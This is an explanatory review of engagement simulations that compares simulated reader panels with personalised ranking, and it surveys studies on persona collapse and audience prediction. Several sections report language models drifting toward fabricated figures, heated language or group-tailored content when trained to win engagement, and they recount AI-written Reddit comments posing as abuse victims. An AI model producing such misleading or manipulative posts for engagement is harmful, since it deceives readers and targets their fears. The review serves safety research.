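# Personalised Matching versus a Single Generic Audience in Engagement Simulations

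## What an engagement simulation measures and what a real feed does

An engagement simulation is an experiment in which simulated readers, usually language models playing people, react to social media posts, and the model that writes the posts learns from their reactions. Researchers run these experiments to see how a language model changes when it is rewarded for readers' responses. Many simulations show every post to the same readers, whereas a social media platform uses software to predict which posts each user will respond to and shows them mainly those. The two set-ups may therefore favour different posts, and a model trained in one may pick up habits it would not have learned in the other.

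### One post, two paths

Suppose inspectors find cracks in a road bridge and the city council closes it until spring. A language model reads the news article and writes a post about the photographs in the inspection report, which show where the steel has cracked and why a bridge of that age tends to crack there. (The bridge is invented, and so are the posts about it below.)

In a simulation, the post might go to a fixed panel of twenty readers. Each reader is a language model with a persona, a written description of the person it has to act as. One is a structural engineer, and the others include a nurse with two children, a retired bus driver and a student. The engineer loves the post. The bus driver, who used to cross that bridge four times a day, is mildly interested, and the other eighteen are not interested at all. The experimenters pool the reactions into a single score, which comes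 out low.

On a real platform, the nurse would probably never see the post, because a system called the ranker selects and orders posts for each user. X (2026), formerly Twitter, has published a ranker that uses each user's history to predict how likely they are to like, reply to or share a post, and orders posts by those predictions. Before this ordering, a retrieval step picks candidates from the enormous number of posts available, and "ranker" here covers both steps. The post about the cracked steel would therefore go to engineers, people who photograph bridges, and perhaps locals who have been arguing about the closure. If one user in a thousand cares about such things, a platform with fifty million users has fifty thousand of them, though the ranker may not find them all.

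A simulation with a fixed panel and a real feed differ in exposure, meaning whether, or how often, a given user sees a given post. In the simulation, the experimenters fix exposure in advance and keep it the same for every post. A generic audience is a single judge or fixed panel that sees every post and whose reactions all go into one score. A real feed instead uses personalised matching, which means the platform shows each post mainly to the users its ranker predicts will respond.

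A varied panel is still a generic audience. Maiorano (2026), in *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?*, set a fixed panel of ten personas beside a single "generic reader", and in the vocabulary of that study only the single reader is generic. For the present question the two belong together, because nobody picked the readers to suit the headline. Giving every reader a different feed is not enough either. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, gave each of their thousands of simulated users a separate feed of forty posts, but they drew the posts largely at random, with no guess about who would like what. (They also trained no writing model, so theirs is a simulation of a platform and not an engagement simulation as defined above.)

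### What counts as engagement

Engagement is a much cruder measure than interest or approval. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), defines it as any score that depends only on what a user does from moment to moment. X's *About your activity dashboard* lists reposts, replies, follows, likes, and clicks anywhere on the post as engagement, so a furious reply counts as much as a grateful one. Platforms have higher aims, such as users who are still content next year, but Narayanan explains that no one has a good way to connect such an aim to the choice of what to show one person right now, whereas platforms can measure engagement with every post almost immediately.

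Engagement can be measured as a rate or as a total. The rate is a post's engagements divided by the number of times the platform showed it, and the total is the number of engagements from everyone who saw it. A post that draws 40 reactions from 1,000 showings has a rate of 4%. One that draws 2,000 reactions from 400,000 showings has a rate of 0.5% but fifty times the total engagement. Narayanan put real engagement rates below 1% on most platforms, so people usually don't respond to a post they are shown.

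On a fixed panel, every post has the same twenty readers, so the post with the higher rate also has the higher total. Simulated readers are also often asked which post they prefer, whereas a platform records what users do. A simulated reader who has to choose between two dull posts will choose one, even though a real user would scroll past both. The simulation thus measures, roughly, the average appeal of a post to a given list of characters who have no choice about reading it, while a feed collects responses from people the ranker selected because they seemed likely to respond.

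### Why researchers simulate readers

The alternative to simulation is to ask people, which is slow and expensive. If twenty readers each compare two posts about each of a thousand news articles, they make twenty thousand comparisons. Once the model has learned from these, it writes differently, and the judging has to start again. Li and colleagues count recruitment, infrastructure and time among the burdens of studies with human subjects. *SimUSER* (2025), a system of simulated users for testing rankers, costs about $13 per thousand users to run. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) add in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* that representative samples of people are hard to get and that nonresponse can bias the results.

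Outsiders also lack the access to change a large platform's ranker and observe the effects. Törnberg and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models*, named the platforms' corporate interests as a limit on large experiments. According to Li and colleagues, the platforms increasingly restrict both collaboration and outside access to their data.

The ethical reason probably matters most in safety research. To test on a live platform whether a model produces falsehoods when it is optimised for engagement, researchers would have to publish those falsehoods. Even a milder experiment went badly when researchers from the University of Zurich spent months posting AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people ask for arguments against their own opinions. The accounts posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others, and the forum's users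 had not consented, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal. After Reddit's chief legal officer announced legal action, the university said that the researchers would not publish, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*. The Zurich team checked each comment by hand for harm, but an engagement experiment would have to let some harmful posts through in order to study them.

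Simulated readers mostly avoid this problem. *From ChatGPT to DeepSeek* (2025) makes this point about research on social conflict and psychological stress, where involving live participants may be inappropriate or harmful. But few people who build such simulations think they can do without real users entirely. Li and colleagues treat simulated users as a supplement to human experiments, as does *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026), which warns particularly about groups that language models portray poorly. That warning matters more here than it might elsewhere, because niche or tailored posts are often meant for such groups.

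### How a score becomes pressure

A score affects the model only when experimenters use it to choose which posts the model learns from. In the simplest arrangement, the model writes two posts about the same article, the readers judge them, and the experimenters fine-tune the model on the winner, adjusting its internal numbers so that similar text becomes more probable. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, did this with a panel of twenty personas, keeping only the post that the majority preferred. Over hundreds of articles, the model learns to do more of whatever the winners had in common. If the slightly more alarming version wins slightly more often, the model will learn to write more alarming posts, even if nobody asks for them.

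The post about cracked steel loses to a version that mildly interests the nurse, the student and a dozen others, despite the engineer's enthusiasm. A model in that position has no incentive to write for engineers again, however many engineers there are in the world. Real platforms also exert pressure, because creators see which of their posts got a response and make more like them. But those responses come from an audience that the ranker has already selected, and some creators may depend entirely on engineers.

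### Sensational, niche and tailored posts

Sensational content uses alarm, outrage or exaggeration to draw a response from most readers. A sensational post about the bridge might read, "They let you drive over a DEATH TRAP for years." Readers can react to it without knowing anything about bridges or even living in the city.

Niche content appeals strongly to a small group and weakly to everyone else. The post about the photographs is an example. A clearer one would be "Page 14: fatigue cracks at the weld, right where the 1968 drawings tell you to look," which is the best thing in the feed all day for perhaps one reader in a thousand.

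Identity-tailored content appeals to readers as members of a political, religious, ethnic or other group. For example, a message might read, "East-bank Catholics: the diversion adds forty minutes to Sunday Mass. The parish bus leaves at nine." This is harmless, and useful to the people it addresses.

It takes little to make a tailored post sensational as well: "They close OUR bridge the week before Easter. They want our church empty." This post is just as tailored to the same parish, but it uses outrage and exaggeration, so many readers from outside the parish would react to it, some with outrage of their own. A tailored post also isn't always niche. A post for the supporters of a large political party may have half the country as its audience, and a panel of twenty would include several of those supporters. A niche doesn't have to be an identity either, since few people who enjoy photographs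 of welds see themselves as a group.

The overlap makes results harder to interpret than the labels suggest. If a model's posts contain more outrage after training, that alone does not show whether the model has learned to direct outrage at everyone or to identify one group and direct it at them.

### The two claims

The suspicion about generic audiences comes down to two claims, both of them comparisons with what the same posts would earn under personalised matching:

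1. A generic audience overstates the reward for broadly appealing sensational posts.
2. A generic audience understates the reward for niche or identity-tailored posts.

The two claims are nearly equivalent in a contest between two posts, because whatever one post loses the other gains, but one claim can be true without the other. A ranker might be excellent at finding the fifty thousand people who care about cracked steel and still reward the death-trap post more than any panel would, because almost anyone may react to that post and so the ranker can show it to almost anyone. In that case the second claim holds and the first fails. The answer may also depend on whether "reward" means engagement rate or total engagement, since the post about the weld could have a very high rate and a negligible total.

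The panel itself can also cause errors. The engineer in the example loved the post because the example gave that reader an engineer's tastes. If a language model plays the engineer and the nurse in much the same way, the panel will miss the niche audience, and a better rule for pooling the scores won't fix this.

No published experiment seems to have tested either claim directly by training the same writing model under both kinds of scoring and comparing the resulting posts. The available evidence is indirect and comes from experiments with simulated panels, descriptions of rankers, models of how creators compete, and studies of what people respond to on real platforms.

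The answer affects how to interpret safety results. Suppose a simulation shows that a model drifts towards alarming and made-up posts when it is rewarded for engagement. If the first claim is right, some of that drift comes from the panel, and the same model might drift less in that direction on a real feed. If the second is right, the model might instead drift towards posts that suit the grievances of one small community and that most of the panel would have voted down. A developer who had read only the simulation would add a filter for loud, false posts, which would miss a quiet, accurate post that played on a small group's fears. If both claims are wrong, the choice of audience matters much less than it seems, and simulations have other problems that need attention.

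Missing a drift towards tailored content would also do more damage than exaggerating the reward for sensationalism. Anthis and colleagues think simulations with language models are ready for cautious exploratory use, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false positives. An exaggerated reward for sensationalism would be a false positive that researchers could investigate and correct, but if the simulation missed the drift, they would have no result to investigate.

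## How simulated audiences score a post

In the social-media part of El and Zou's experiment, every contest starts from a news article. The articles come from a collection of CNN and Daily Mail stories, 1,024 for training and another 1,024 for testing. The writing model is either Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both small models that anyone can download and retrain. Its prompt asks for a post "aimed at getting the most likes, while staying faithful to the facts". The model reasons in private first and then writes, and it does this twice, so each article yields two competing posts. (El and Zou ran the same procedure on sales pitches for electronics and on campaign speeches.)

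Twenty simulated readers then see both posts. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, plays all twenty. For each reader, it gets a short biography of a fictional person and an instruction to choose the post that this character would "like". The two examples El and Zou print are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, who loves playing with her dog, and a bitter Shakespearean actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. Each reader writes some thoughts about the posts and then picks one. The prompt doesn't offer the option of liking neither.

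In rejection fine-tuning, the simpler of two training methods, the experimenters fine-tune the writer model on the post that most readers picked, along with the reasoning that led to it, and discard the other post. They ignore the margin, so a post that won 11 to 9 counts as much in training as one that won 20 to 0.

The other method, text feedback, also uses the readers' thoughts. The writer still learns to produce the winning post, but it must also predict what all twenty readers wrote about the pair. Training tries to make this quantity small, averaged over the articles:

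$$-\log p(\text{winning post} \mid \text{article}) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{20} \log p(\text{thoughts of reader } i \mid \text{article, both posts})$$

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to a piece of text, and λ sets how much weight the readers' thoughts get (El and Zou set it to 1). This method also trains the model on the opinions of readers who preferred the losing post, which rejection fine-tuning discards along with the post. But the formula doesn't include the persona, so the model learns what readers think about such posts without learning which kind of reader thinks it, unless readers mention that in their thoughts.

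### What the training changed

El and Zou compared posts from the trained model with posts from the untrained one and reported how far the trained model's win rate rose above 50%. Qwen gained 7.5 points with text feedback, winning about 57.5% of the contests, and 5.4 points with rejection fine-tuning. Llama gained 2.4 points with text feedback and 2.8 with rejection fine-tuning. In their abstract, El and Zou call Qwen's 7.5-point gain a 7.5% engagement boost, but it comes from forced choices and is not an engagement rate.

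GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, then checked the posts for disinformation. The table shows the share of posts it flagged, first with simulated readers based on the biographies and then with a second panel, described below, whose members have only a demographic profile.

| Writer and panel | Before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, biographies | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
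| Llama, biographies | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Qwen, demographic profiles | 2.70% | 2.38% | 4.79% |
| Llama, demographic profiles | 5.86% | 4.39% | 5.66% |

The top row shows the paper's headline result, a 188.6% relative increase in Qwen's flagged posts, from about 17 in 1,024 to about 49. Llama's flagged posts fell from about 80 to 57, though it still had more than Qwen after training.

"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here. GPT-4o checked whether a post contained numbers or other quantitative claims that were missing from the source. In El and Zou's example, the article reports at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta and the trained model writes 80, a serious error in such a story. But a post could call the closed bridge a DEATH TRAP and pass this check, as long as it didn't invent a figure. A human check agreed with GPT-4o's labels on 18 of 20 posts. A second check looked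 for posts that encourage dangerous or illegal acts. With text feedback, Qwen's share of such posts went from 1.60% to 1.86%, a difference of fewer than three posts in 1,024.

Neither social-media measure shows whether the posts became more sensational. El and Zou's closest measure is in the election task, where they used GPT-4o to detect charged phrases such as "the system is broken". The share of speeches with such language rose for both models, with both training methods and both panels. For Qwen with the biographies, it rose from 26.7% to about 30%. This is some evidence that a generic audience rewards heated language, at least in campaign speeches, but it doesn't show that a matched audience would reward it less.

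### A different panel, and real people

For the second panel, El and Zou replaced the biographies with five randomly assigned traits for each reader: age, sex, education, income, and whether the person lives in a city or the countryside. Both models again learned to win, gaining between 2.4 and 5.8 points on social media. The rise in disinformation recurred in only one of the four cases, Qwen with text feedback, where it went from 2.70% to 4.79%.

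The table also shows roughly how noisy these figures are. Before training, 1.66% of Qwen's posts were flagged in one set of runs and 2.70% in the other, while Llama's figures were 7.78% and 5.86%. The panels can't have caused these differences, because the models hadn't yet learned from either one. Random variation in the posts or the choice of articles therefore seems to move the figure by a point or two. El and Zou's error margins come from running GPT-4o's check three times, so they don't cover this kind of variation. Qwen's three-point rise with the biographies still stands out, but Llama's falls may be little more than noise.

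El and Zou suggest a reason for the difference between panels. Populist language and exaggerated marketing may appeal broadly across demographic groups, whereas disinformation may work through a reader's worldview and life experience, which appear in a biography but not in a demographic profile. This conjecture bears on the claim that generic audiences overstate the reward for sensational posts. If readers differ only in traits such as age and income, the safest way to win a majority may be to write something that works on all of them.

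Real people took part only in the sales task. El and Zou showed them 49 pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and the other after training with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. The 38 participants who passed attention checks preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% from simulated readers. The significance test treats the 925 choices as independent, but each person made about 24 of them, so the evidence is probably somewhat weaker than the reported p-value of 0.00016 suggests.

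This test supports the idea that GPT-4o-mini can stand in for people who have to choose between two sales pitches. It doesn't test the whole method, because the human participants were a generic audience too. Nobody selected them for a product, and everyone in a group compared the same pairs. The test therefore can't show what would happen if a ranker chose the readers, and it involved no social media posts.

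Using one model for all the readers creates a further problem. During text feedback, the writer learns to predict text by GPT-4o-mini, which then judges the posts. El and Zou point out that a simulated audience may favour posts that match its own style. They also tried GPT-4o-mini as the writer, which should have less of that style left to learn. On social media, text feedback made it one point worse than before training with the biographies and two points better with the demographic profiles. That is consistent with the concern about style, though a result from one model is weak evidence. If the concern is justified, a phrase that GPT-4o-mini rates highly could raise the scores from all twenty readers at once and be mistaken for broad appeal. Persona collapse, in which one model gives its many characters answers less varied than those of real people, would make this worse.

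### What the majority vote leaves out

Both posts cover the same article, so comparing them can't show that there is an audience for bridge engineering or any other topic that isn't in the news that day. The writer can only choose an angle. For an article about a bridge, it could write about page 14 of the inspection report or call the bridge a death trap.

Suppose the model writes both posts, and eight of the twenty readers love the one about page 14. The other twelve find it dull and pick the one about the death trap without much enthusiasm. Rejection fine-tuning then removes the post about page 14 from the training data, instead of giving it a smaller reward in proportion to its eight votes. A post that delighted 40% of a platform's users would be an extraordinary success, so this rule can discard posts with wide appeal.

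El and Zou's prompt also gives the writer model no description of the panel of readers, and the model can't write one post for Dorothy and another for the actor. But over a thousand articles, it can learn what the panel as a whole tends to like.

This means that a majority vote doesn't rule out identity-tailored posts. If twelve of the twenty readers belonged to the same church, posts written for that church would keep winning, and the writer would learn to produce them without being told why. A group with only two members on the panel wouldn't have this effect on what the writer learns, unless posts written for it also pleased outsiders. El and Zou's demographic panel is particularly bad at detecting this kind of tailoring. Its profiles don't mention religion, politics or ethnicity, so a post for east-bank Catholics has no readers who are described as Catholic. The writer could still learn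 to address country people or the young, for example, if the panel included enough of them.

### Letting readers pick one post from many

The scoring rule in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) is more favourable to posts that appeal to a minority of readers. In the paper's social media simulation, 16, 32 or 64 language models act as marketing agents, each promoting an assigned product. Every round, each agent writes a post of up to 200 words. GPT-5-nano then plays 64 simulated readers, who each see the posts from every agent still in the competition and either pick one or abstain. The posts are in a fresh random order for each reader, because position can affect the choice. An agent's reward is the number of readers who picked its post.

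Each agent sees its own score and some of the most successful posts from the previous round, which it can use to write a better post in the next. A simulation lasts up to fifteen rounds, and each agent can see the last five. The votes affect agents through their prompts and don't change their weights, whereas El and Zou change the model itself.

Each of the 64 readers can vote for one post or abstain, so with sixteen agents the average post gets at most four votes. A post that eight readers choose does well even though the other 56 passed it over, while a post that everyone likes second best gets no votes. A post with niche appeal can therefore succeed where a majority vote would eliminate it, provided that enough of its audience is on the panel. Letting readers abstain also makes the simulation a little more like a real feed.

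The panel is still a generic audience. One product in El and Zou's examples is a case for a particular Garmin watch. A real platform could look for people who own that watch. In the simulation, the score of an agent given that product depends on whether any of the 64 readers want one, and Ye and Steinhardt draw those readers from a pool of 339 personas taken from El and Zou. The agent can't switch to a more popular product. Part of its score therefore reflects the product it was given, whereas in El and Zou's contests both posts have the same subject and only the writing differs.

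### Single judges and panel averages

The majority vote and the choose-one vote record which post a reader prefers, but not by how much. Ye and Steinhardt also use the majority vote in a separate simulation, where two chatbots answer the same request and five personas choose the better answer. The chatbot with more votes gets a reward of 1, whether it wins 3 to 2 or 5 to 0.

A panel average is the mean of the readers' individual scores, so it can reflect how strongly readers feel if they score on a scale. *Learning to Make Friends* (2025) uses a version of this rule in a simulated social network where agents both write and read posts. Part of each agent's reward is the average net response to its posts, divided by the number of other agents. The division matters for niche content because ten delighted readers raise the reward far more in a network of twenty agents than in one of a thousand.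 Because the response is net, hostility can cancel out approval, unlike on X.

With a single judge, one reader or one scoring model produces the whole score. *CHASE* (2026) simulates content creators who revise their documents over twenty rounds to rank higher with one language model. The model never changes, but across six subject areas the features it rewarded became less closely connected to quality as rated by independent judges. The setting is closer to AI-powered search than to a social feed, but it shows that creators can drift away from quality by adapting to a single unchanging judge, even without any disagreement among readers.

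Meta has used a single scoring model in a real product. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a model that suggests variations on an advertiser's text. The researchers first took pairs of past Facebook ads that had the same image, title and targeting but different wording. They trained a scoring model to give a higher score to the wording with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by showings). They then trained AdLlama to write text that scored highly, with a penalty for length. In a ten-week trial with about 35,000 advertisers, those who had AdLlama got click-through rates 6.7% higher than those who had a model trained only to imitate good ads.

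AdLlama falls between a single generic audience and personalised matching. Its scoring model gives each text one score, as a single judge would. But the clicks behind that score came from people whom advertisers had targeted and Facebook's delivery system had chosen, so an ad for a small group could reach that group before anyone counted its clicks. Jiang and colleagues kept the targeting the same within each pair of ads, so the model could learn which wording works better on a given audience, but not how much an ad gains from reaching the right audience.

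### Does a panel predict clicks better than one judge?

The evidence so far doesn't show that ten or twenty varied simulated readers predict an audience better than one generic reader. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* compared a panel's average scores with those of a single generic reader on headlines from Upworthy, a news site that tested several headlines for the same article on its visitors. With GPT-4.1 playing the readers, the panel found the most-clicked headline in 42.0% of cases and the generic reader in 61.7%. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the figures were 39.1% and 54.8%. Each headline received thirty scores under both methods, so the generic reader's advantage didn't come from having more attempts. The result applies to only one panel of ten, though, and in a looser comparison using Reddit posts, the panel was better at picking the winner.

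Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, used the same archive to compare a wider range of scorers. They gave each scorer two headlines for the same article and asked which had drawn more clicks. On 600 pairs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, acting as a single judge, was right 70.2% of the time. A weighted mixture of personas played by Claude Sonnet 5.5 was right 71.0% of the time, which is no real difference. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, reached 87.0% after they fine-tuned it on real clicks.

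Without that fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B did little better than chance. Jung and An asked it to imagine scrolling through a feed and choosing a headline, much as El and Zou ask their simulated readers to do, and it was right on 53.7% of the full set of 2,892 pairs. It also favoured headlines phrased as questions, which got fewer clicks. A writer trained on its preferences would presumably learn to use questions that real people are less likely to click. El and Zou's readers run on a different model and may not make the same mistake, but this result shows that a sensible-looking prompt doesn't guarantee a realistic reader.

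Both comparisons are limited to a generic audience of real people, because Upworthy designed its tests to split visitors at random between headlines. A scorer that predicted those visitors' clicks perfectly could still be wrong about a headline that a ranker showed only to nurses.

### Scoring for one reader at a time

A simulator can also predict how one particular person will respond. Li, Xu and colleagues trained such a simulator on records from a Chinese short-video platform (*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, 2026). It reads a user's history, including what they liked, shared or disliked, and predicts their reaction to a new item. The researchers then used it to train a small recommender, which proposes several items for each user. The simulator predicts the rating from 1 to 5 that the user would give each item, and the recommender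 learns to propose items with higher ratings. Because each item is rated only for the user it is proposed to, a welding video can get a 5 for a welder regardless of how a nurse would rate it.

This is much closer to personalised matching than any of the four scoring rules, but it doesn't yet test what a writer would learn, because the recommender only chooses among existing items. The simulator also leaves out exposure by design. It predicts how a user would react to an item, not whether a platform would show it to them. Researchers training a writer with such a simulator would still have to decide which users' reactions count towards a post's score, whereas on a real platform the ranker determines this.

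## Whether simulated readers differ enough to form niches

GPT-4o-mini simulates all twenty of El and Zou's readers, so persona collapse could give them all the same taste. Even a perfect ranker would then find no reader with a particular interest in the post about cracked steel.

It helps to split a reader's liking for a post into three parts. For reader i and post p,

$$s_{ip} = a_p + t_{ip} + e_{ip}$$

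where a is the post's appeal to the whole panel, t is what this reader's own tastes add or subtract, and e is chance, the part that would change if the same reader saw the same post again. A ranker can gain only from t. If t is close to zero for everyone, choosing the readers achieves nothing, and a generic audience and personalised matching will rank posts the same way. An experimenter who compared the two on such a panel would find no difference and might wrongly conclude that matching doesn't matter.

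### Measuring persona collapse

The most detailed measurements come from Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*. They gave eight language models the same 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes such as age, occupation, religion, politics, hobbies and medical history. Each model filled in a standard personality questionnaire as each persona, rating 44 statements from 1 to 5. They compared the results with answers from 2,058 real people in the United States. Each set of 44 answers is a point in a 44-dimensional space, so the real people form one cloud of points and each model's personas form another.

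Xiao and colleagues' first measure, coverage, is the fraction of real people who have at least one simulated character near them. A character counts as near if it falls within a sphere around the person that is just large enough to contain a fixed number of their nearest human neighbours. Coverage ranged from 0.06 to 0.80, depending on the model.

Coverage can be high even when variety is low, because a line of characters could pass through most of the spheres even if the characters differed in only one way. Xiao and colleagues therefore also estimated the local dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which similar characters differ, from how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours on a line and quadruples it on a flat sheet. The human figure was 14.4, while seven of the eight models scored between 4.6 and 7.3,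 including the one with the best coverage.

When Xiao and colleagues increased the number of personas from 50 to 1,100, coverage and local dimension rose only slowly and stayed far below the human level. A panel of a thousand simulated readers would therefore probably have much the same problem as a panel of twenty.

The prompts may partly explain the low dimension. They give each persona a low, neutral or high level on each of the five traits the questionnaire measures, whereas real people vary continuously on these traits.

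Characters can still differ from one another despite collapse. The models that followed their personas most closely exaggerated the assigned traits. With Qwen3-32B, the average gap between "high" and "low" personas was 13.7 standard deviations, whereas psychologists call a gap of 2 huge. The models often left out other attributes. When they introduced themselves in character, they stated their gender in 89% of texts and their country in 86%, but their age in only 30% and their social class in 23%. One model refused to play an accountant who was neurotic, disagreeable and uneducated, saying that the profile contradicted itself.

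On the bridge panel, the simulated engineer might love any post that mentions welding, because "engineer" is in the persona. The bus driver's grudge about the diversion might never appear, because nobody wrote it down. Such a panel could have niches, but mainly those the experimenters wrote into the personas.

### What the questionnaire leaves open

Xiao and colleagues also had the personas judge 131 moral dilemmas. Political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variance in any model's answers, and Qwen3-4B gave the same answer for all 1,144 personas on 17 of the dilemmas. If simulated readers responded to posts this way, both political camps would respond similarly to a post written for one of them. But the test didn't compare the personas' answers with those of real people. The prompt asked for an impartial judgment on whether the narrator or someone else was in the wrong, and politics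 may not affect real people's answers much either.

Collapse also varied with the task. CoSER-Llama-8B, a model trained for role-play, answered "3" to 83.7% of the personality items but used the widest range of answers on the dilemmas. Qwen3-4B had the best coverage on the personality items but the narrowest range on the dilemmas. Neither task involved reacting to social media posts, so the results don't show how much these models would collapse when simulating readers.

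MiniMax-M2-Her, another role-play model, had a local dimension of 22.3, well above the human figure, but it had the lowest coverage of all, 0.06, and followed its personas only loosely. Three self-introductions it wrote as the same character differed almost as much as those it wrote as different characters. In the formula's terms, most of its variety was e and very little was t.

None of the eight was a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, so the models that play El and Zou's and Ye and Steinhardt's readers are untested here. (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was among the eight, but El and Zou used it as a writer.)

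### Longer personas, and more of them

Adding detail to personas can make them less distinct. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activations as the models answered questions in character, then measured the distances between different personas' activations. In a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average distance fell from 14.38 when personas had only an age and a gender to 5.90 when they also had an education, a decision-making style and a background. Length alone didn't cause the drop, since longer descriptions of the same attributes didn't consistently shrink the distances.

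Distances between activations are only a proxy for behaviour, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues also tested the models' answers. They picked pairs of demographic groups that disagreed strongly in real data, had models play both groups, and checked whether the pairs that disagreed most in reality also disagreed most in simulation. The correlation was −0.37 for GPT-4o rating the look of websites, and the highest correlation for any model on any task was 0.30. Using only pairs with strong disagreement tends to weaken a correlation, though it wouldn't by itself make one negative.

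Another of their tests comes close to simulating a matched audience. GPT-5.2 searched the web and wrote detailed profiles of each brand's typical customers. Simulated customers based on such profiles predicted whether the brand's tweets had drawn high or low engagement. They were right 47% to 54% of the time, depending on the industry and the type of profile, about as often as a model with no persona. Simulated readers given only an age and a gender were right about 62% of the time. At least in this test, describing the target audience in detail didn't produce readers who responded like that audience.

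Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, found a similar limit on detail but a more encouraging result for larger panels. Seven models answered 100 open-ended questions as twenty characters, and Yao measured how varied their opinions were. One sentence giving an occupation produced most of the gain in variety. Adding a name, age, race, gender and home town reduced variety on three of the models. When Yao split the twenty characters into four groups of five, however, 59% to 82% of the kinds of opinion in each group were missing from any other group. (Splitting answers from a model with no persona gives about 30% by chance.)

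More characters therefore did bring in more opinions. This result and Xiao and colleagues' could both be right, although they seem to conflict, because Yao counted opinions in free text without a human benchmark, whereas Xiao and colleagues measured how much of the human range the answers covered. Readers can give different reasons for choosing the same post, so the comments from El and Zou's readers could look varied even if their votes hardly differed.

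Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, reviewed 21 simulation studies and found that fewer than half assessed whether the simulated people varied as much as real ones. Most of the studies that checked found that the simulated people varied less.

### Split votes and lasting tastes

In at least one comparison, simulated votes were more evenly split than human ones, although persona collapse might be expected to make them lopsided. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to simulate the participants in 29 studies, in which organisations had asked a total of 2,073 people to choose between designs, mostly for websites and apps. GPT-4.1's favourite matched the human favourite in 53% of 78 tasks. On a scale where 1 means an even split, its votes averaged 0.93 and the human votes 0.86. The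 set-up may have encouraged even splits, because GPT-4.1 worked from a description of the whole audience and wrote answers for up to twenty participants at a time.

An even split doesn't show that readers have different tastes, though. A niche needs readers who keep liking the same kind of thing, and if twenty readers all tossed coins, their votes would also usually come out close to even. In that case, the eight who picked the page 14 post today would be a different eight tomorrow, and a ranker could learn nothing from them.

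Moltbook, a Reddit-like site where all the users are AI agents, offers a rough test of whether language models have such lasting tastes. In *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026), Li, Han and Zhang used ten weeks of activity by about 175,000 agents in more than 6,000 forums. They trained recommendation methods on the first nine weeks and tried to predict which new forums each agent would post or comment in during the tenth. The table shows the share of an agent's new forums that appeared in each method's top ten suggestions, averaged over agents.

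| Basis for the suggestions | Share of new forums found |
|---|---|
| The most popular forums | 2.3% |
| Forums that tend to share members with the agent's past forums | 2.4% |
| A learned profile of the agent's tastes | 1.5% |
| Forums used by similar agents | 1.5% |
| Similarity to the agent's own past posts | 0.6% |
| The agent's persona description | 0.1% |

The top two methods, one using an agent's past forums and the other recommending the most popular forums to everyone, were statistically tied. Persona descriptions alone were almost useless, and adding them to the better methods brought no consistent gain. An agent that called itself "crypto-native", for example, didn't reliably turn up in the crypto forums.

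Sparse data can't be the whole explanation. Even among the 1,228 agents with at least 100 posts and comments in the training period, the learned profile found 0.24% of the new forums, compared with 0.84% for the shared-membership method. Li, Han and Zhang suggest that agents built on the same few language models may share the same biases. They also point out that the agents' configuration files don't have to specify any content preferences and that agents keep little or no memory between sessions.

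However, the test leaves out some of the best evidence of taste, because Li, Han and Zhang excluded every forum that an agent had already used. If an agent had spent ten weeks in a forum about bridges, for example, that wouldn't count. The persona descriptions were also thin, with a median of 33 characters, and 37% of active agents had none. And nobody had asked the agents to react as particular human readers, as a simulated panel is asked to do. The result weakens the assumption that a persona gives a model stable interests, but it doesn't show that a panel has none.

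### Whose liking for alarm?

If personal tastes are weak, the shared appeal a determines most votes. It may reflect what people in general would like, but it also includes any bias in the model.

In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) measured the models' own preferences without using reader personas. They repeatedly gave three models 100 real posts from X and asked them to recommend ten. When the models were told only to rank the posts, the share about news and social issues was 27.6 percentage points higher among the chosen posts than among the rest. Across prompts, the models also favoured longer posts and generally chose more negative and more opinionated ones. They over-represented authors on the political left and right and under-represented centrists.

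GPT-4o Mini, which plays El and Zou's readers, seems to favour negative posts only slightly. *Polarization by Default*, an earlier audit by Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026), tested it and two other models on posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit, with sentiment scored from −1 to +1. When prompted to choose the most engaging posts, GPT-4o Mini made choices that were 0.027 more negative than the average post on offer, compared with 0.153 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.134 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. It favoured polarising posts more clearly, by an average of 0.134 on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking for "popular" posts led to more positive choices than asking for "engaging" ones. El and Zou's readers instead choose which of two posts they would "like", so these figures can't be applied to them directly.

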